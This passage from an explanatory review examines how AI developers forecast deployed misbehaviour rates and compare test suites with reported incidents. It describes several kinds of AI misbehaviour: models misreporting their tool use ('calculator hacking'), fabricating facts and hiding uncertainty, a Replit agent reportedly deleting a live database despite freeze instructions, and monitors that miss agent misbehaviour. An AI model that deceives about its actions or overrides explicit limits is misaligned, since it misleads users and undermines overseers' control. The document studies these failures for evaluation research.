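| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.0059 | 0.199 |
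| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.0469 | 0.6567 |

The final p-value in the paper's main text, 0.0469, is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they made the last two corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made their method look worse. One improved the estimates from the difficult prompts, and the other replaced a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate of 74 per 100,000 with the correct 267.7. The April forecasts used an improved version of the simulation, so only the March forecasts fully preceded the release, and they did not clearly beat either rival method.

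The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline for this task, because the researchers converted scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

The previous model's rates were a much stronger baseline. The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was no lower. The simulation was closer in only 3 of the 9 categories where the real rate changed by less than 1.5×, but in 8 of the 11 where it changed more.

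The results for lying about tools show why a developer might still want the simulation. The rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198.2, so a company that relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. For fabricated facts, however, the old rate of 267.7 was much closer to the real rate of 322.3 than the simulation's forecast of 127.2. Both behaviours are common, so they strongly affect the average penalty.

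### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, down from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations. Users' requests were then the right ones, so any remaining error had to come from the replay environment. The gap between the two simulations measured the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead. The two effects multiply:

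forecast ÷ real rate = (effect of older conversations) × (effect of the replay environment)

They can also cancel. If older conversations doubled a forecast and the environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed it.

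This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't know what users will ask next month. However, the result comes from a period when ChatGPT changed gradually, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents in September 2026, for example, it had no earlier ChatGPT conversations that showed how people would use them.

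Testing agents also poses a problem that better software can't fully remove. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses while GPT-5.5 continued about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave GPT-5.4 a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the record of the original task, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

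Another GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the material, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is a large improvement, but the same model was both imitator and judge, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both over eight rounds. Developers most need the forecast when the new model does something the old one never tried, and the record of the original task helps less in those cases.

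### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. Three models each wrote new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Estimates from these replies had a mean error of 2.44× against real ChatGPT rates, compared with 1.75× for estimates from recent production traffic (p = 0.00014). The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

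WildChat did surprisingly well given its age and the unusual people who contributed to it. Sheahan and Carroll report in their companion blog post that it even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in deployment. GPT-5.1 could not have copied this behaviour from the older chatbots in WildChat, so the behaviour came from GPT-5.1 itself. Old requests can therefore reveal a new fault if they still give the model an opportunity to show it.

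Predictions based on WildChat were far less accurate for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. According to the blog post, errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the post's mean error of 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must come from different calculations, which the post does not explain, and a few very large errors may account for the 37. A second measure of error, which allows for chance variation in rare events, was also significantly worse for the agentic categories, so the finding that predictions were worse for these categories is more reliable than the estimate of how much worse.

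Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. To simulate this, the researchers hid the reasoning traces from the grader and measured the forecasts for misalignment again. The paper and the blog post give different results.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error with reasoning visible | 2.5× | 3.6× |
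| Mean error with reasoning hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll say that some numbers differ because they analysed more models. The categories also differ a little. Only the paper has a misalignment category for statements that the model is being tested.

Both sources suggest that hiding the reasoning from the grader makes the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). But the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as a fact. A reader who sees only the final answer often can't tell whether the model knew it was guessing.

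OpenAI ran its own safety software and graders on both the WildChat replies and the production traffic, so the two sets of figures were directly comparable. Outside researchers, such as academics, would face a further difficulty that this test did not include, because they would have to build their own grader and would have no production rate to check it against.

### Agreement with Petri's synthetic audits

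Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 11 models from four companies, and their ranking almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The correlation between the two was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

The match is surprising because Petri's long conversations are designed to elicit serious misconduct from a model, while many of the WildChat prompts were very short. The OpenAI model that judged the WildChat replies also had no list of categories to guide it.

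Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats reveal dangerous tendencies or whether the WildChat and Petri rankings both mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts. If ordinary chats do reveal dangerous tendencies, inexpensive tests would provide evidence about dangers that are hard to test directly. Researchers could investigate by breaking Petri's score into its parts. If the WildChat ranking matched Petri's results on deception among models that invent facts equally often, common faults would be a less likely explanation.

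Richard Ren and colleagues had already found something similar in 2024. In *Safetywashing*, they combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including those on TruthfulQA. Others did not, and on tests of hazardous knowledge, more able models were rated less safe because they knew more. The title refers to the risk that a developer will present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

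Ren's shared factor is general ability, and Sheahan and Carroll suspect one of general good conduct, but the two may overlap. Newer models tend to be more able, and both the WildChat and the Petri scores improved over time. Two tests that merely favoured newer models would rank the 11 models in much the same order. With so few models, it would be hard to control for age and ability and still learn much.

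The ranking also has smaller weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### What the forecasts leave out

The "real" rates in these studies come from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. They also used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

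The same filter removes conversations from both the forecast and the data used to check it, so comparing the two can't reveal what was removed. If the heart patient attached his test results, opened a Temporary Chat or switched off data sharing, his conversation would be missing from both, and the forecast could still be perfectly accurate for the conversations that remain.

Grading errors can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose the grader misses half of all harassment, both in the simulation and after release. A real rate of 60 per 100,000 then appears as 30 in both, and the forecast looks exact. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its graders' results, which is narrower than predicting harm. None of the 20 categories covers dangerous medical advice in general, so the grader would have no label for the heart patient's case even if it were run on his conversation.

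The audit for new kinds of failure ought to help with gaps like this one, but there is little evidence that it does. Williams and colleagues report that no new kind of misaligned conduct occurred in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate above about 3 per 100,000 replies. Their conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 replies. The only direct evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was unusually common.

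OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a similar monitor for coding agents. The company removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see whether the monitor would still catch it. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3 or higher. Human reviewers mainly read cases at level 3 or higher.

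The method is likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then reweighting the results to correct for the imbalance. That would help with rare failures in familiar kinds of conversation, but it would still miss failures that need a new tool or an unfamiliar kind of request, so developers also need adversarial tests.

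### Forecasts that others can check

OpenAI has since included these forecasts in its release documents, where outsiders could in principle compare them with later results. In the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, the company called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

By July, OpenAI was more confident. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, with no significant change in other categories. OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. When GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations, the median error was down to 1.2×. That figure covers only forbidden content, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has solved the problem with calculator hacking.

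The same document says that OpenAI could not fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then. In April it forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the change in measurement. A forecast is of little use as a public commitment if the developer can't later measure the outcome in the same way. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks.

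In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024), Chan proposes a "prediction evaluation", which checks how well a developer can predict its model's results on tests that someone else controls. Suppose a developer asks a regulator to approve a model and submits its test results. The regulator writes new, more varied tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer, but does not let it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions. If the predictions are little better than guesses, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other claims about the model and could ask for more testing or delay the release.

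Scoring such predictions fairly is difficult. If a model fails 95% of the tasks, a developer who predicts failure every time will be right 95% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, which would expose this strategy. A regulator might also want to penalise a developer more for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it, but developers could then exaggerate every ability to avoid the larger penalty.

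Chan also raises the more basic question of whether a regulator would learn more by running extra tests instead of asking for predictions. The regulator would learn more about the model that way, but predictions help it assess the developer's judgement, which matters when it has to rely on that judgement in situations nobody has tested. But the regulator's new tests are still tests, so a developer could predict every result correctly and be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

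OpenAI's study checks its forecasts against real use, but OpenAI made the forecasts, held the logs and supplied the grader. No independent replication seems to have been published. Outsiders can do parts of the work. For example, Kaur's comparison, which showed how little adversarial prompts resemble real queries, also found that the two best-known sets differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary use. But comparing the wording of prompts doesn't measure how often any model fails. A full replication would need production traffic from another developer, and Williams and colleagues have asked other companies to test public datasets against their own traffic.

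## Comparing suites with reported incidents

Few people outside an AI company can see its logs, so outsiders who want to know what goes wrong in real use often turn to incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. These databases are also selective, but in different ways from a test suite, so comparing the two can reveal harms that the suite leaves out.

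### How a harm becomes a record

Researchers mostly use three incident databases. Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in reports, mainly news articles, and human editors decide which to accept. The OECD's monitor automatically collects clusters of news stories and uses language models to pick out the incidents. People curate AIAAIC by hand, and it covers controversies as well as incidents.

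*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters a case must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can pass all these filters within days. If a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, the harm may go unnoticed because no single victim can see the pattern. The heart patient's case would probably also go unnoticed, since he is pleased with the advice.

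Legal reporting duties add little to the public record. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires the reports to be published.

The number of records can also overstate the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. One reason for the duplicates is that the monitor may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, excluded the OECD monitor because of its automatic curation and broad definition of an incident.

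### 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI played a material part and someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. The OECD monitor supplied 86% of these incidents. The researchers excluded duplicates but acknowledge that the databases may still list related events separately.

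Two researchers coded the harm to the child, any wider harm, and the one failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance or product design | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model errors and unreliability | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Harm to dignity and identity is the largest category of harm to individual children, with 475 incidents. Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation account for 447 of these. Psychological harm, which includes compulsive use and self-harm, is second with 409.

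Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is not enough to predict the kinds of harm most often reported for children. The researchers did not run any benchmarks, check which ones the systems had passed or count what benchmarks cover, although the title suggests that the systems had passed benchmarks. They infer the gap from the table, reasoning that if most failures arise outside the model, tests of the model should miss them.

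This inference depends on the failure codes, which are less reliable than the harm categories. Agreement between the two coders was 0.67 for failures and 0.73 for harms, where 1 is perfect, and Jiao and colleagues call findings based on the failure codes provisional. The codes also don't separate failures that a test could catch from those it couldn't. For example, in 2023 Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study treats this as a failure of deployment, not a model defect, but the *Washington Post* article it cites describes tests that revealed the problem. A suite could include the same requests and tell the model the user's age.

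Other cases support the argument better. A 14-year-old died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI persona for months. As Jiao and colleagues point out, such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule, so a benchmark of single questions and answers would miss it. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An accuracy test can estimate how often the detector makes such mistakes, but not how the police will respond.

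The collection also includes incidents involving robotaxis and video recommendations, which a chatbot suite does not need to cover. No single suite should therefore be expected to cover all 1,331 incidents.

### What developers and researchers worry about

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compare the risks that developers and researchers name with the harms in incident reports. The risks named by developers come from model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of 461,181 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial. The risks named by researchers come from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The incidents are 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

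All three sources use the same seven categories, five of which appear below.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers write mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical limitations (37%). These concerns are relevant, since the two categories also account for about half of the incidents, but developers write much less about fraud and manipulation.

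Rao and colleagues describe malicious use and misinformation as blind spots for both developers and researchers. Malicious use makes up 22% of incidents but only 4% of the developers' list. The researchers' 17% is much closer, and the lists count different things. A framework may mention fraud once, while the database can record every reported fraud. The percentages must also add up to 100, so when thousands of developers copy a standard paragraph on bias, the share of every other risk falls. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections. The paper gives the same main percentages for the list without duplicates and for all 37,401 mentions, so it is hard to tell how much copying affects them.

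Model cards also don't reliably show what developers test. A developer may test for fraud without mentioning it on the card, or warn about bias without testing for it. The comparison is better evidence of which harms people think of, which affects what they later test.

The choice of incidents can also change the results. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied only generative AI incidents. They found malicious use in 198 of their 499 cases, and most cases harmed people who weren't using the system. They cite an earlier study of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was to direct users and was not malicious. They plausibly attribute the difference to generative AI, but part of it may arise because they coded their cases by hand and the earlier team used language models.

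### Turning an incident into a test item

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is designed to help people who build tests, and contains 487 public records of events involving agents and other autonomous systems. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. Labels show what kind of system was involved, what set off the event, who or what acted, and whether anyone suffered real harm.

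Evaluators can apply the same labels to their own test cases and look for kinds of incident that have no test. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, one of the prompt-injection benchmarks described earlier. Its 1,054 cases correspond to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system, and every case begins with an attacker planting an instruction. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm.

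InjecAgent can still be a good test of planted instructions, but a good score on it is no evidence about the other 92 failures. It also doesn't represent all agent benchmarks. Of the 40 in the earlier review, 14 placed the main pressure to misbehave in the task or in the agent's own tendencies.

Kumar and colleagues also generate test scenarios from the records and use the labels to find gaps in the resulting suites. They mention this only briefly and give no results. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

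One of their records shows what turning an incident into a test involves. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. A tester could turn this into an item in four steps:

1. Build a sandbox with an imitation company database and give the agent a command line.
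2. Tell the agent twice that a freeze is in force and that it must not change anything.
3. Ask it to investigate a fault that rebuilding the database would appear to fix.
4. Mark the run as a failure if the agent alters or deletes any data.

The tester has to invent much of this. None of the registry's 487 records establishes what access the agent's tools had, so the tester must guess how easily the Replit agent could delete the data. For 390 records, the sources don't show how any safeguards performed. The fault in step 3 is a guess about what might lead an agent to misbehave. The item also leaves out whatever happened earlier in the real session, and the agent may detect that the company is fake.

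The test item also can't show how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many agents have worked through a code freeze without trouble. A failure shows that an agent can ignore such an instruction, but a pass shows only that it followed the instruction when one invented scenario gave it a reason not to.

Automatic conversion can lose even more. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, retrieved about 250 incidents by keyword and judged 90 relevant to children. She used 13 that involved education and a person interacting with an AI system. A small language model then wrote five requests for each incident from its title and description. The instructions required requests with harmful intent and ruled out innocent questions. The test therefore can't represent a pupil who asks an honest question and gets a false answer, even though Kong's categories include inaccurate knowledge.

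Of the 65 resulting requests, 37 concern cheating. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, missed about half of the 65. But Llama Guard's standard list of hazards has no category for cheating, so some of the misses may reflect a different definition of "unsafe".

### Does a common incident mean a missing test?

It is tempting to conclude that a harm is under-tested if it is common in incident databases and rare in suites. But the number of records depends on three things:

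records = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes a record

Suppose people use an image tool a million times, it produces a harmful fake once in 1,000 uses, and one fake in 100 reaches an incident database. That makes 10 records. Now suppose people ask a chatbot about medicines 10 million times, it gives dangerous advice at the same rate, and one case in 10,000 reaches an incident database. That makes 10,000 failures, ten times as many as the image tool's, but only one record.

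Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing figures for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimate that conversations with bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million over the same period, but that all relevant conversations rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million. The failure rate would then have fallen from 60% to about 33%.

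These estimates are rough, and the researchers' model gives only a 59% probability that the rate fell while use grew. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so they probably overstate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. If they overstate it by a similar amount in both years, the rate could still have fallen.

More test items aren't always the best response to a high failure rate. The school near Baltimore could have known exactly how often its detector gave false alarms and still sent armed police to the student. The school needed someone to check the image before sending police. For a companion app, limiting how it presents itself to children may help more than adding another thousand test questions.

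A lack of reported incidents is even weaker evidence that developers test for a harm too much. Databases can't record a catastrophe before it happens, such as one caused by AI-designed biological weapons. Effective tests can also keep a harm out of the databases by letting developers fix the failure before release. Rao and colleagues similarly consider slow social harms worth researchers' attention, even though few reported incidents involve them.

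Using incident records only to find gaps in a suite avoids most of these problems. A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen in use, and if no test in the suite could reveal that failure, the suite has a gap. To decide which gap to fill first, a developer needs to know how severe the harm is and how often it occurs, and the number of records is a poor guide to either.

### When two selected sources agree

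Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when their selection effects are independent. Epidemiologists use this idea to estimate how many cases two lists have both missed. If one list has a cases, the other has b, and m appear on both, then

estimated total = a × b / m

If one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 cases. The first list contains half of the second, so it probably contains half of all cases. But if both lists come from the news, they will tend to share the dramatic cases and miss the private ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

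Suites and incident databases can share selection effects. Kong found that most of her 90 incidents fitted categories already in expert guidelines. That could mean the guidelines are thorough, but the experts may have read the same news stories, and Kong notes that reported incidents tend to be extreme. In the Agent Incident Registry, 285 of the 487 records come from researchers' demonstrations or disclosures of security flaws, so a suite that matches the registry largely agrees with other people's tests. Only five of those 285 records involved real harm.

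If a suite finds a failure that no incident report describes, the product's safeguards may be stopping it, users may never create the conditions for it, or victims may not report it. Production logs could help distinguish the first two explanations, but they may contain no clear sign of harms that victims don't report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies to find harms too private or diffuse to reach the news. A survey asking heart patients whether they changed their medication after talking to a chatbot could find cases that both the suite and the incident databases miss.
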